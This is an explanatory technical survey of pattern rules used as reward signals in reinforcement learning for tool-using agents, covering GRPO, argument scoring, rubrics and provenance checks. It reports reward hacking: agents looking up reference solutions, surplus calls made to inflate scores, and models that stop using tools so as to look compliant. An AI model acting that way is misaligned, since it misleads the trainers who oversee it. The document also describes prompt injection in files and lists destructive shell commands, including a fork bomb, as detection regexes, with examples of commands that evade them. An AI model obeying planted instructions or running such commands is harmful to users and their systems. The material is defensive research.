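# Pattern rules on shell commands and API arguments as reward signals

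## What pattern rules score, and how the score reaches the model

AI developers train language models to use tools, such as a command line or a payment service, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an optimiser makes high-scoring kinds of output more probable. Most of the score usually comes from the outcome reward, which depends on the result, such as whether a repaired program passes its hidden tests. Another part can come from pattern rules, which are fixed programs that check whether each action the model takes matches a forbidden or required form. One rule might flag any shell command that overwrites a shared code history, and another might flag a refund above a set limit. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it maps everything that has happened so far to a next action.

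### The agent loop

An attempt at a task runs as a loop. The policy reads the task, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call: a structured request to run a named function with named arguments. Software around the model, usually called the harness, parses the request and runs it in an environment, often a container (an isolated system that the trainer can reset). The result goes back into the conversation, and the policy writes its next call with that result in view. The loop stops when the policy declares the task finished or reaches a limit on turns. The full record of messages, calls and results is the trajectory, which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, write as

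$$s_k = (r_1, \mathcal{T}_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_k, \mathcal{T}_k, o_k)$$

with $r_i$ for the reasoning at step $i$, $\mathcal{T}_i$ for the tool calls and $o_i$ for what came back. Pattern rules work mainly on the middle term.

*Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a simple version of the loop for shell agents. Each turn, the model writes either one command or a signal that it is done. The harness appends the command's output, error messages and exit code (a number indicating success or failure) as the next user message. In one of the two container types the harness supports, a single shell session stays open for the whole attempt, so files, environment variables and running processes carry over between turns. A command's effect can therefore depend on something the model typed ten turns earlier.

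After the loop stops, a verifier tests the result, and the pattern rules run on the recorded calls unless they already ran on each call live.

### API calls and bash calls

A call to an ordinary API arrives already divided into parts. A refund might look like this:

```json
{"name": "refund_order",
 "parameters": {"order_id": "A-1182", "amount": 45.0, "currency": "EUR"}}
```

The tool's published schema lists each field's name and type in advance, so a rule about amounts can read `amount` directly and compare it with another number.

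A bash call has the same outer shape and very different contents:

```json
{"name": "bash",
 "parameters": {"command": "cd src && grep -rl old_name . | xargs sed -i 's/old_name/new_name/g'"}}
```

This is a single field of type string, but it contains a small program. The program enters the directory `src`, lists every file there that contains a certain word, and passes the list to an editor that rewrites each file in place. The tool's schema doesn't describe the string's grammar, which includes programs, options, operands and the operators `&&` and `|` that join them. The names of the changed files don't appear in the string because the shell determines them only when the command runs.

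### Three kinds of rule

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The regex `git\s+push\s.*--force` matches `git push origin main --force`, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history. A regex matches text without parsing shell syntax, so it is quick to write but easy to get wrong on shell commands.

A command parser splits the string according to the shell's grammar before any rule applies. It splits `rm -r build && make` into two commands, the first with program `rm`, option `-r` and operand `build`. A rule can then flag `rm` when it has a recursive option and an operand outside the project folder. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) parses command strings into syntax trees in this way. Its rules flag, among other things, a third identical command in a row and chains of only delays or commands that do nothing, such as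 `true`.

An argument check tests a named field of an API call. For example, a rubric template in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) requires a field called `amount` to be between 0 and 1,000. The template also applies regexes for words such as "password" and "secret" to tool arguments, so a single template can mix different kinds of rule.

Some rules depend on more than a single call. Loye and colleagues' template can cap the number of calls to a tool or require one tool to run before another. The rule engine in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) takes the state before the action as a second input, so it can check whether an agent has read a file before overwriting it.

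### False positives and misses

A rule can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless call that the rule flags. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful call that no rule flags. Two ratios summarise them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful calls flagged}}{\text{all calls flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful calls flagged}}{\text{all harmful calls}}$$

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 calls, 20 of them harmful, and a rule flags 50 calls, 16 of them harmful. Its recall is 16/20, or 80%. Its precision is only 16/50, or 32%, even though it flagged just 34 of the 980 harmless calls. Precision is normally low when harmful calls are rare, because even a small error rate on the many harmless calls produces more false flags than correct ones.

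Whether a false positive matters depends on what happens after a match. *AuraForge* (2026), a project on training coding agents, used a deliberately broad rule to flag runs in which an agent might have looked up the reference solution, then had a language model examine each flagged run. A false positive there only gave the model one more run to read. The rules *FrogNano* (2026) used for the same purpose had a precision of 5.7%, with the judging model confirming 31 of 546 flagged runs as cheating. If those rules had triggered penalties directly, nearly all of the penalties would have gone to runs the judging model did not confirm as cheating.

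Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to search the unflagged calls for harm. The *AuraForge* judge examined only flagged runs. Its finding that agents retrieved the solution in 16% of 5,174 runs is therefore best read as a lower bound, leaving aside any errors by the judge.

### From a score to a changed policy

The usual training algorithm in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each task the trainer samples a group of attempts, often eight or so, and scores each one. The score that counts is relative: how much better or worse an attempt did than the others at the same task. In the notation of Qian and colleagues, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

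$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\eta$ a constant that prevents division by zero. The optimiser then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, within a limit on how far one update may go.

If four attempts all pass the hidden tests and each earns a reward of 1, the mean is 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. If a rule then subtracts 0.5 from one attempt because it contained a forced push, the mean falls to 0.875, and the advantages become about +0.58 for the three clean attempts and −1.73 for the fourth. A rule can have the same effect in a group where all four attempts fail. Li and Shi argue for path penalties on the grounds that an outcome reward gives no gradient when every attempt in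 a group succeeds or every attempt fails, and that a rule can supply the missing difference in reward.

If all four attempts contain the forced push, the penalty lowers every reward and the mean equally, so it cancels out of the advantages. A rule therefore affects training only when some attempts break it and others do not. When the attempts' outcomes tie, dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the size of the penalty, so subtracting 0.05 instead of 0.5 still gives −1.73. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the fourth attempt would receive −0.375 for the larger penalty and −0.0375 for the smaller.

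The advantage acts only on text that the policy wrote. During training, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) masks the tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) that came from tools, so the policy learns which calls to make without learning to imitate their output. Standard GRPO gives all the policy's tokens in an attempt the same advantage, so a bad command in an otherwise excellent attempt becomes more likely unless the rule's penalty lowers the attempt's score below the group mean or the trainer applies the penalty specifically to the command.

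### Four uses of a verdict

Trainers put the output of a pattern rule to work in four ways:

- They add it to the reward. Loye and colleagues combine the results of many checks into one weighted score for the trajectory and give that score to GRPO.
- They filter or rank training data with it. The developers of the coding model *IQuest-Q1* (2026) audit trajectories with rules and a judging model and exclude confirmed cheating from training.
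- They attach it to the offending tokens. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties that fall only on the tokens of a malformed tool call.
- They block the call. During the same model's training, a rule stopped any call that contained both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and the agent received a message naming the prohibited action.

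The scores used as reward can also be used to rank responses. As a comparison method, Loye and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They sampled twelve responses per task, scored them, and kept the best as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one.

Applying a verdict to tokens requires a reward for each step. Wang and colleagues give a flagged step the lower of −1 and the reward it would otherwise have received. A flagged step in a successful attempt that would have received 1.5 drops to −1, while one already at −1.2 is unchanged. They apply this rule only on tasks where none of the group's attempts succeeded or at least 75% did. On other tasks, the outcome alone determines the reward, even for flagged steps.

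One project can combine several uses. The *IQuest-Q1* report describes blocks during the attempt, exclusion afterwards and, in its reinforcement learning design, penalties for violated constraints. Cases detected by its audits also inform new blocking rules. A block alone doesn't reduce the reward, but the policy loses a turn and whatever it would have gained from the call. Tu and Tu also penalize blocked actions. Their reward formula gives task success a weight of 0.60 and the severity of blocked actions a weight of −0.75, so a sufficiently severe attempt outweighs a completed task even though the environment prevented any damage.

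### Why trainers use rules on text

A pattern rule can check a command in a tiny fraction of a second, without a second model. The same call in the same recorded state always gets the same verdict, and a person can trace a surprising score to a named rule, then read and correct that rule. A language model acting as judge is slower, less consistent, and harder to inspect and correct, and training can exploit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues introduced their command rules because a judging model scored part of the workflow, and they expected the policy to learn rituals, such as running the same test several times to give the impression of repeated repair attempts.

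Some criteria are also hard to write as rules. Loye and colleagues implemented every criterion as a programmatic check except whether the agent had refused a request, because keyword lists miss indirect refusals and flag clarifying questions as refusals.

The other reason is that pattern rules cover the steps an agent takes. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* notes that a correct final result does not guarantee good tool use along the way. Hidden tests, for example, pass both an agent that found a bug and one that copied the fix from the project's history. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) addresses such shortcuts with a monitor that logs the commands, network accesses and git operations of every trajectory during training. Some requirements don't affect the result at all. For example, a task can succeed whether or not the agent checks a precondition before acting. Li and Shi call such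 constraints outcome-neutral, and in their experiments policies trained on outcomes alone broke them in nearly every episode.

### Text and effect

A pattern rule checks the text of a call, but any harm comes from what the call does when it runs. The same text can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the system, and calls written differently can have the same effect.

OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex notes that ordinary requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to `rm -rf` or `git reset --hard`. The same `rm -rf` command can delete temporary build files, as the user wanted, or the only copy of a week's work. OpenAI's training for this problem rewarded the outcome, whichever commands the model used. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model received positive reinforcement if it did not revert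 them.

The task matters as much as the state. In Tu and Tu's example, an agent asked to read a bug report and suggest a patch doesn't need to write anything, while one asked to copy information into a database does. Their system assesses each action twice. Before execution, a program parses the command's family, options, paths and redirections. Afterwards, an audit checks changed files, running processes and service records for effects the parsing may have missed, and the system uses the higher of the two risk estimates on each dimension. But if the system blocks a call, there are no effects to examine, so it judges the call by its text alone.

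## Checking the arguments of API calls

An API call arrives in separate fields, so the main work in checking it is deciding what each field should contain. Some training tasks come with a reference call, a recorded right answer that a program compares with the model's call. When many different calls would be acceptable, the program can still test for things that no acceptable call contains. Whether some values are right also depends on where the agent got them. For example, an account number that the user provides is part of an instruction, but the same number may be part of an attempted theft if the agent found it in a stranger's email.

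### Matching against a reference call

Qian and colleagues cut longer conversations into single steps, so each training example holds the dialogue so far and the calls that should come next. The reward program compares the predicted calls $P$ with the reference calls $G$ in three ways. For tool names, it divides the number of names found in both sets by the number found in either:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

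For parameter names, it computes the same ratio for each reference call $G_j$ and the predicted call $P_j$ paired with it, then adds up the ratios. For parameter values, it counts exact matches. With $K$ for the set of parameter names in a call:

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K(G_j) \cap K(P_j)|}{|K(G_j) \cup K(P_j)|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in K(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

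The program keeps whichever pairing of calls gives the highest total, $R_{\max}$. A perfect answer would total $S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |K(G_j)|$, and a last step rescales the result to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

A separate format reward adds 1 when the reasoning, calls and reply appear in the required order. The correctness score has a wider range so that the model gains little from correctly formatted output that contains a wrong call.

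Suppose the reference is a refund of 45 euros, and the model gets the amount wrong, leaves out the currency and adds a field of its own:

```json
reference: {"name": "refund_order",
            "parameters": {"order_id": "A-1182", "amount": 45.0, "currency": "EUR"}}
predicted: {"name": "refund_order",
            "parameters": {"order_id": "A-1182", "amount": 54.0, "reason": "damaged"}}
```

The tool name matches, which earns 1 point. The two calls share two of their four distinct parameter names, which earns 0.5. One of the three reference values matches, which earns another 1. The total is 2.5 out of a possible 5, which rescales to 0, the middle of the range.

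Now suppose the model calls `charge_order` with all three parameters correct, and so charges the customer 45 euros instead of refunding them. The name score is 0, but the parameters get 1 + 3 = 4 points out of 5, which rescales to 1.8. This call therefore scores higher than a call to the right tool with a wrong amount. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object to additive scoring for this reason and make the credit conditional. In their reward, a call to the wrong tool gets 0 whatever its arguments. A call to the right tool gets 0.4, plus 0.3 if its parameter names are exactly right, and another 0.3 if the values are all right too.

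Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, give no partial credit at all. Their program parses the call into a dictionary, so the order of the parameters doesn't matter, and pays 1 only if the tool name and every argument match and the output has the required format. Leaving format points aside, the three rewards score some possible answers to the refund task as follows:

| Model's answer | Qian and colleagues (−3 to 3) | Liu and colleagues (0 to 1) | Zhang and colleagues (0 or 1) |
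|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Right tool, wrong amount, one field swapped | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Charges the customer instead | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct refund, sent twice | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a gap in both partial-credit schemes. Their formulas reward each reference call for finding a partner and take nothing away for a leftover call to the same tool. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, saw models trained on this kind of coverage score make surplus calls, since each extra call is another chance of a match. They subtract a penalty once the number of calls exceeds a budget:

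$$B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of reference calls. With $\beta = 0.5$, a task with four reference calls has a budget of six. The slack is there for legitimate exploration, and removing the budget's adaptive part cost about 9 points summed over three benchmarks. But a task with one reference call has a budget of two, so the second refund would still be free. Catching it takes a rule about refunds in particular.

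The evidence on partial credit is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of their reward and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of function calls. The all-or-nothing version reached 84.82%. Giving 0.2 for correct format alone lowered that to 83.74%, and giving a further 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. The second drop came entirely from the more realistic half of the test, as the score on the other half rose slightly. They suspect that the model was optimizing for the easier partial rewards. None of their variants gave credit for individual arguments, though, so the experiment doesn't test the scheme of Qian and colleagues.

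Liu and colleagues did test the all-or-nothing reward, on the same base model but a different benchmark, API-Bank. With all else equal, it reached 60.47%, the additive reward 64.32% and their own conditional reward 66.67%. One plausible reason for the disagreement is the amount of training signal. Liu and colleagues sampled only four attempts per task from 4,000 examples, and under an all-or-nothing reward, four slightly wrong attempts get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues drew on nearly 70,000 examples, so losing some this way would have mattered less. Each result is a gap of a few points on one benchmark, so neither settles which reward is better. The conditional reward at least keeps some partial credit without rewarding the right arguments to the wrong tool.

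A trainer who has reference calls can also skip the reward and train the model to imitate the calls (supervised fine-tuning). Qian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked far better. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.38% on BFCL after reinforcement learning and 36.53% after imitation on the same data. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, got nearly the opposite result across six model sizes. Imitation won 15 of 18 comparisons when test and training data came from the same source. On data from other sources, reinforcement learning won 29 of 54, with an average lead over imitation of less than a point. Their imitation runs updated only a small set of added weights, which beat updating the whole model on all three datasets in a side experiment, so a stronger imitation baseline may explain part of the difference from Qian and colleagues'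 result. Imitation is therefore a simpler alternative to rewarding matches with a reference call, but it can't replace a prohibition in the same way, because a prohibition supplies no correct call to imitate.

### Equal values written differently

The test $G_j[k] = P_j[k]$ compares values literally, so it fails if the reference amount is the number 45.0 and the model writes the string "45.00". The refund's score then drops from 3 to 1.8, the same score the model would have received for charging the customer.

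Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models on synthetic copies of two workplace APIs, the issue tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence, and awarded points for each correct argument. In one task, the agent had to move a ticket to a new status by passing a transition id. The API's schema declared the id as a string, but the checker's stored answer was an integer. The smaller model followed the schema and missed a bonus that the larger one received. A reward like that teaches the model to send the wrong type, and the training curve would not show the error.

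Later systems convert values to a common form before comparing them:

- Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, convert numeric strings to numbers and ignore whitespace in text.
- Liu and colleagues put the whole call into one canonical form and normalise the arguments before scoring.
- Laskar and colleagues treat numeric strings as numbers and ignore upper and lower case. They use the same code for the reward and the final test, so the model trains on exactly what they measure. The drawback is that a mistake in the comparison would distort both numbers in the same direction and escape notice.

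Normalisation can also merge values that differ. Converted to numbers, the order ids "0071" and "71" become the same order. Ignoring case is harmless for a currency code and wrong for a password or for a path on a Linux system. The safer course is to choose the comparison field by field:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

def same_value(a, b, kind):
    if kind == "amount":                      # 45.0 equals "45.00"
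        return Decimal(str(a)) == Decimal(str(b))
    if kind == "currency":                    # "eur" equals "EUR"
        return a.strip().upper() == b.strip().upper()
    return str(a) == str(b)                   # ids, passwords, paths
```

The last line would have avoided the Jira error, since it compares 31 and "31" as text. Vissa and colleagues tuned each of their rewards by hand and doubt that this can scale to hundreds of endpoints, but they point out that much of the work can be derived mechanically from the schema. The programmer can use the required fields to choose which arguments to score, and the program can penalise values that don't match the declared types or the lists of allowed values.

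Normalisers can't handle free text, because the body of an email or the wording of a search query can differ from the reference in every word and still be right. Abdelaziz and colleagues rely less on exact values. In their main coverage score, a call counts as a match if it includes all the parameter names of the reference call, and matching values add only a smaller bonus. They also run each call on a live test server and give a third of the validity score for a tool that exists, a third for required parameters of the right type, and a third for running without an error. This detects an account number that doesn't exist, but not a real account that belongs to the wrong person.

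### Prohibitions

A prohibition states what a call must not contain and leaves the rest open. Loye and colleagues write theirs into a rubric, a structured list of yes-or-no criteria made for each training task. In their format, part of a rubric for the refund task might look like this:

```json
{"tool_use_safety": {
   "must_not_call_tools": ["delete_customer"],
   "max_calls_per_tool": {"refund_order": 1},
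   "tool_call_sequence_constraints": {
     "precedence_rules": [{"before": "get_order", "after": "refund_order"}]}},
 "argument_safety": {
   "argument_constraints": [
     {"tool_name": "refund_order",
      "parameters": [{"name": "amount", "type": "float",
                      "constraints": {"min": 0.0, "max": 45.0}}]}]}}
```

The cap of one call blocks the second refund that previously got through. The numeric bound accepts "any amount up to the price of the order" without specifying a correct amount. The sequence rule requires the agent to look up an order before refunding one, but it names only the tools and doesn't require both calls to concern the same order. An agent that looked up order A-1182 and then refunded order B-2040 would satisfy it.

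Other fields in the template can require a particular tool to be called, or to be called first or last, and can reject tools or arguments not declared in the task. Two other parts of the rubric cover the final reply and whether the task was completed. GPT-5.1 writes the rubric for each task from this template, and a program discards any rubric that refers to a parameter the tools don't have.

Each of the four parts gets the weighted share of its criteria that the attempt met, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the parts, with weights that depend on the type of task:

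| Part of the rubric | Harmful request | Sensitive but legitimate | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Suppose the refund counts as sensitive, the argument part has four equal criteria, and the agent breaks only the bound on the amount. The argument part scores 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the whole attempt scores (2.5 + 2.0 × 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5, or about 0.88 instead of 1. Because averaging makes a serious error look small, the format has an option to mark a criterion as non-negotiable, so that breaking it gives the entire part a penalty score. If that score were −1, the same attempt would score about 0.53.

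The instructions to GPT-5.1 say "Regex sparingly" and reserve regexes for constraints that hold every time. For the final reply, a forbidden pattern should match something that appears only in unsafe output, such as a secret key with a fixed prefix and length. The instructions warn against topic words because a ban on "drugs" would also punish a reply that declines to help with drugs. The template's own sample regex for "password" has a similar problem, since it would flag an agent that emails a customer a link titled "Reset your password".

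To check the quality of the generated rubrics, Loye and colleagues had people revise 200 of them. The revised versions were generally stricter, so the model had tended to write rules that were too lenient. On a reward scale from about −1 to 1, scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of the revised ones by a weighted average of 0.115. Scores differed by about as much (0.120) between rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote for the same tasks on separate occasions.

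The training set had 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful requests. The experiments compared the rubric with a much coarser rule adapted from earlier work. The coarse rule rewards refusing a harmful request without calling any tool, using only tools on a safe list in a sensitive task, and calling any tool at all in a benign one. It doesn't check arguments. On Qwen3-8B, average risk over four safety benchmarks was 52.7% before training, 24.2% with the coarse rule and 15.9% with the rubric, so a rule that checks only which tools an agent calls achieved most of the reduction. Accuracy on BFCL fell from 83.7% to 80.8% with the coarse rule and 79.5% with the rubric. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the rubric's lead in risk shrank to 1.6 points (24.8% against 26.4%). The third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, stopped producing usable tool calls under the coarse rule. With the rubric it kept working, and its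 risk fell from 37.1% to 28.2%.

In an ablation of the rubric, removing the argument checks raised the measured safety score by 6.2 points, to 90.3%, but cut BFCL accuracy by 3.8 points, to 75.7%. Removing the checks on tool use lowered the safety score by 5.7 points, and removing the checks on the reply lowered it by 12.0. Loye and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which the model learns to use tools properly from the argument checks, and without them looks safer on the benchmarks but completes less.

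This reading fits the numbers, since a model that makes fewer or clumsier calls has fewer chances to do harm in a benchmark that counts harmful actions. An argument bound also partly encourages calls, because a well-formed call within the bounds earns credit. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the argument rules. In harmful tasks, which make up 85% of the training data, these rules carry 0.5 of a total weight of 6, or about 8%. Their share is largest in the 235 sensitive tasks, at about 24%. Removing them there also raises the share of the tool-use checks from 29% to 38% of the reward, which could by itself make the model more cautious. The result is weak grounds for dropping argument checks, but it is a good reason to report task completion with any safety score, since a trainer who looked only at safety would have removed the part of the reward that kept the agent useful.

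### Where a value came from

A bound or list can't check whether `send_money` is paying the right person when the right person changes with every request. This matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or email, and the agent reads them through a tool and obeys. The resulting call can be well-formed, with a valid account and a modest amount. A rule can catch it only if it can check whether the account number came from the user or from the tool's output.

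Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, builds rules that take the origin of information into account. The "policy" in the title is a written set of rules for the agent, not the model in training. Before each call, a program goes through the conversation and rebuilds a store of facts sorted by origin. Text from the user's turns goes into one part and text from tool results into another. A third part holds counterparties, meaning names or account numbers from the sender or recipient field of an account record. A fourth lists sources that the user told the agent to rely on. Text from a tool result never moves into the user's part, regardless of any claims it contains about itself.

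Each rule names some tools, a condition on the store and the sentence of the written rules that it enforces. For payments the condition is roughly:

```
recipient_unknown(call) =
    call.recipient does not appear in any user turn
    and call.recipient is not a known counterparty
```

Suppose a user writes "Pay the bill in invoice.txt, to Northside Water, account ACC-204", and the file contains the bill and a planted instruction to transfer money to ACC-971. A payment to ACC-204 passes because that number appears in the user's turn, while a payment to ACC-971 fails because that number appears only in the file. Other conditions check whether the user supplied a new password, named the hotel being booked or the file being deleted, or asked for any change.

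Two of the systems above also trace values, but with a different list of trusted origins. Acikgoz and colleagues have one copy of a model invent practice tasks for another, and they reward the first copy when the values in the reference call appear word for word in the question. In Abdelaziz and colleagues' training conversations, a call may contain a password or token only if it appeared in an earlier user turn or tool output. This check stops the model from learning to invent passwords, but it would accept one injected through a tool output, because it allows any password found there.

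Literal tracing works well for names, addresses and identifiers, which people copy, but poorly for computed values. If the user asks to pay half of last month's rent, the right amount may not appear in the conversation. For this reason, Yu's payment rules check the recipient but not the amount.

### Training on provenance verdicts

Yu used these verdicts to train Qwen3-8B on the banking, travel and office work domains of AgentDojo, a benchmark that injects instructions into an agent's tool results. The model attempted each training task several times, with and without attacks, and the program replayed all 2,351 attempts through the rules. In the paper, the reward is task success minus a penalty for each forbidden call, but training doesn't require choosing the size of the penalty, because it only sorts attempts into good and bad.

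The model first trained on 158 of its own attempts that had succeeded without a forbidden call, then on 113 preference pairs for the same tasks. In each pair, the preferred attempt also succeeded without a forbidden call. The rejected attempt contained one, and the program cut it off right after the turn with that call.

Other runs changed only how the program chose the rejected attempts. The table gives results on held-out tasks under attack, with nothing blocking the calls. An attempt is "violating" if it contains a call that the rules forbid.

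| Training | Rejected attempts that break a rule | Violating attempts | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| First stage only | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Rejected: failures with no forbidden call | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Rejected: any failure | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Rejected: the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
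| Rejected: rule broken, cut at the forbidden call | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Preference training alone did not improve compliance, as the row with no forbidden calls shows. Violations fell as the share of rejected attempts that broke a rule rose. The control had fewer pairs, 73 against 113, but a run with 73 rule-selected pairs reached 6.2%, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap. The size of the effect is less certain than the small spread between training runs suggests. The held-out set has only 23 user tasks, each combined with many attacks, and when Yu resampled whole tasks, the advantage over the control ranged from 11 to 45 points.

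Selecting training data by successful attacks stopped attacks as well as selecting it by rules did, but left twice as many rule violations. Many forbidden calls never complete an attacker's goal, so a label that marks only completed attacks misses them. The violation rate favours the rule-trained model because the same rules were used to select its training data and to grade it. The attack rate avoids this bias because it comes from the benchmark's own test.

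Cutting at the forbidden call seems to help, though the evidence is weak. When Yu cut the same rejected attempts at a random turn instead, violations rose from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single run. The interval for the difference ran from 0 to 17 points on the tasks that every version completed without technical errors. A random cut can fall before the forbidden call, so the rejected text contains no offence, or well after it, so training also penalises harmless steps. Cutting the successful attacks at their first write (a call that changes something) didn't produce a similar gain.

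Training also reduced violations in conditions it had not covered. They fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under a differently worded attack, and from 34.8% to 16.7% on office tasks when training had covered only banking and travel. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

### The lost travel tasks

The overall completion rate for Qwen3-8B does not reflect a failure in travel, where completed tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. Among travel tasks that required the agent to change something, completion fell from 64.3% to zero. Both such tasks in the held-out set needed a calendar entry, and the trained model had stopped creating calendar entries. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts, although some of the earlier ones were injected payments to accounts the rules accepted. Part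 of the gain in compliance came from the model learning to avoid certain tools.

Yu traces this to the training data. To learn "pay only people the user named", a model needs examples of permitted payments as well as forbidden ones. The pool of clean attempts contained no permitted use of `send_money`, so "never pay" fitted the data equally well. Tools not covered by a rule, such as the one for creating files, kept their normal rate of use. But permitted examples weren't sufficient. The pool had 25 legitimate calendar entries, and the model still stopped using the calendar tool. Limiting the rejected attempts for each tool to twice its legitimate uses raised overall completion to 43.9% but left travel at 16.7%.

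The model had partly learned to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones. In 41 test situations where the next call could go to either kind of target, its rate of forbidden calls fell from 56.1% before training to 0% after, and its rate of permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%. All the permitted calls it made after training were payments or emails. It made no hotel bookings or calendar entries, even when they were permitted.

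In one extreme case, an airline customer service agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations after preference training against rule-breaking attempts. It broke no rules and still passed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably ones where the right outcome was to change nothing. Judged only by its violation rate, the run would have looked perfect, so Yu also reports the number of write calls.

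Some of the examples were lost because of faults in the rules. The condition "the user asked for a change" checks for one of twelve words, such as "send", "pay" or "update". One user wrote "add an event", and because "add" isn't on the list, the rule rejected the requested calendar entry. Another user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number was printed in a file. The payment rule can't distinguish this from an injection. In 26 of the 71 successful training attempts that the rules marked as violating, they rejected exactly what the user had requested, and none of these attempts could serve as an example of permitted use. Yu recommends a quick test before training, which is to run the untrained model's attempts through the rules and look for requested changes that they reject. On these rule sets, the test identified five such tasks and the rule responsible for each, but the training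 had used the rules unchanged.

That test finds false positives but not misses. A payment to anyone already in the account history passes, even if an attacker asked for it. The list of request words shows only that the user wanted some change, not which one. In one recorded attack, an injected calendar entry got through because the user had asked for something else. The payment rule also accepts any account number that appears in a user turn, so it would allow a transfer to ACC-971 even if the user had written "never send money to ACC-971 again".

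## Matching shell commands with regular expressions and parsers

A payment call has a separate field for the recipient, so even a flawed rule about recipients checks the right value. A bash call has only a command string, so a rule must first identify which program the command runs and what that program acts on. The simplest rules skip this step and search the string directly. A parser can extract most of the needed information, but some facts that determine a command's effect aren't in its text.

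### Nine patterns for destructive commands

HPCOpenenv is a small open-source environment for training agents to repair broken Linux machines. The Hugging Face user huggingmenfordays published it for a 2026 hackathon under the title *sysadmin-env*. The agent faces a fault, such as a web server that won't start, and issues one shell command per turn. A grader rates the machine's health from 0 to 1. Each turn's reward is the gain in health, minus 0.01 for the turn, plus a one-off bonus for certain diagnostic commands. The environment recognises these commands by regex. For example, running `nginx -t`, which checks the web server's configuration, earns 0.08.

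Another nine regexes describe destructive commands:

```
(^|\s)rm\s+-rf\s+/($|\s)
(^|\s)rm\s+-rf\s+--no-preserve-root($|\s)
(^|\s)mkfs(\.|\s|$)
(^|\s)shutdown(\s|$)
(^|\s)reboot(\s|$)
(^|\s)halt(\s|$)
(^|\s)kill\s+(-9\s+)?1($|\s)
(^|\s)(dd|truncate)\b.*(of=|>)\s*/(etc|boot)(/|\s|$)
:\s*\(\)\s*\{\s*:\s*\|\s*:\s*&\s*\}\s*;\s*:
```

The environment runs each command in a sandbox and then searches the command's text for these patterns, ignoring case. On a match, it discards any progress the command made, returns a reward of −1 and ends the episode. *OS Expert Env*, a similar environment, intercepts destructive commands before they run and deducts 10 points. HPCOpenenv's training code also uses the nine patterns in a separate safety reward for GRPO. This reward, defined in *reward functions*, deducts 1 point for every matching command, as much as solving the task earns.

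The first pattern consists of seven pieces:

```
(^|\s)   the start of the command, or a space, tab or line break
rm       the letters "rm"
\s+      one or more spaces
-rf      exactly these three characters, in upper or lower case
\s+      one or more spaces
/        a slash
($|\s)   the end of the command, or another space
```

The opening group prevents a match inside a longer word that happens to end in "rm". The closing group requires the slash to stand alone, so that the pattern covers only the root folder, which contains every other folder on the machine. Some ordinary commands give these results:

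| Command | Match? | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /` | yes | correct | Every piece fits |
| `rm -fr /` | no | miss | The letters come in the other order |
| `rm -r -f /` | no | miss | A space follows `-r`, not an `f` |
| `rm -rf /home` | no | miss | An `h` follows the slash |
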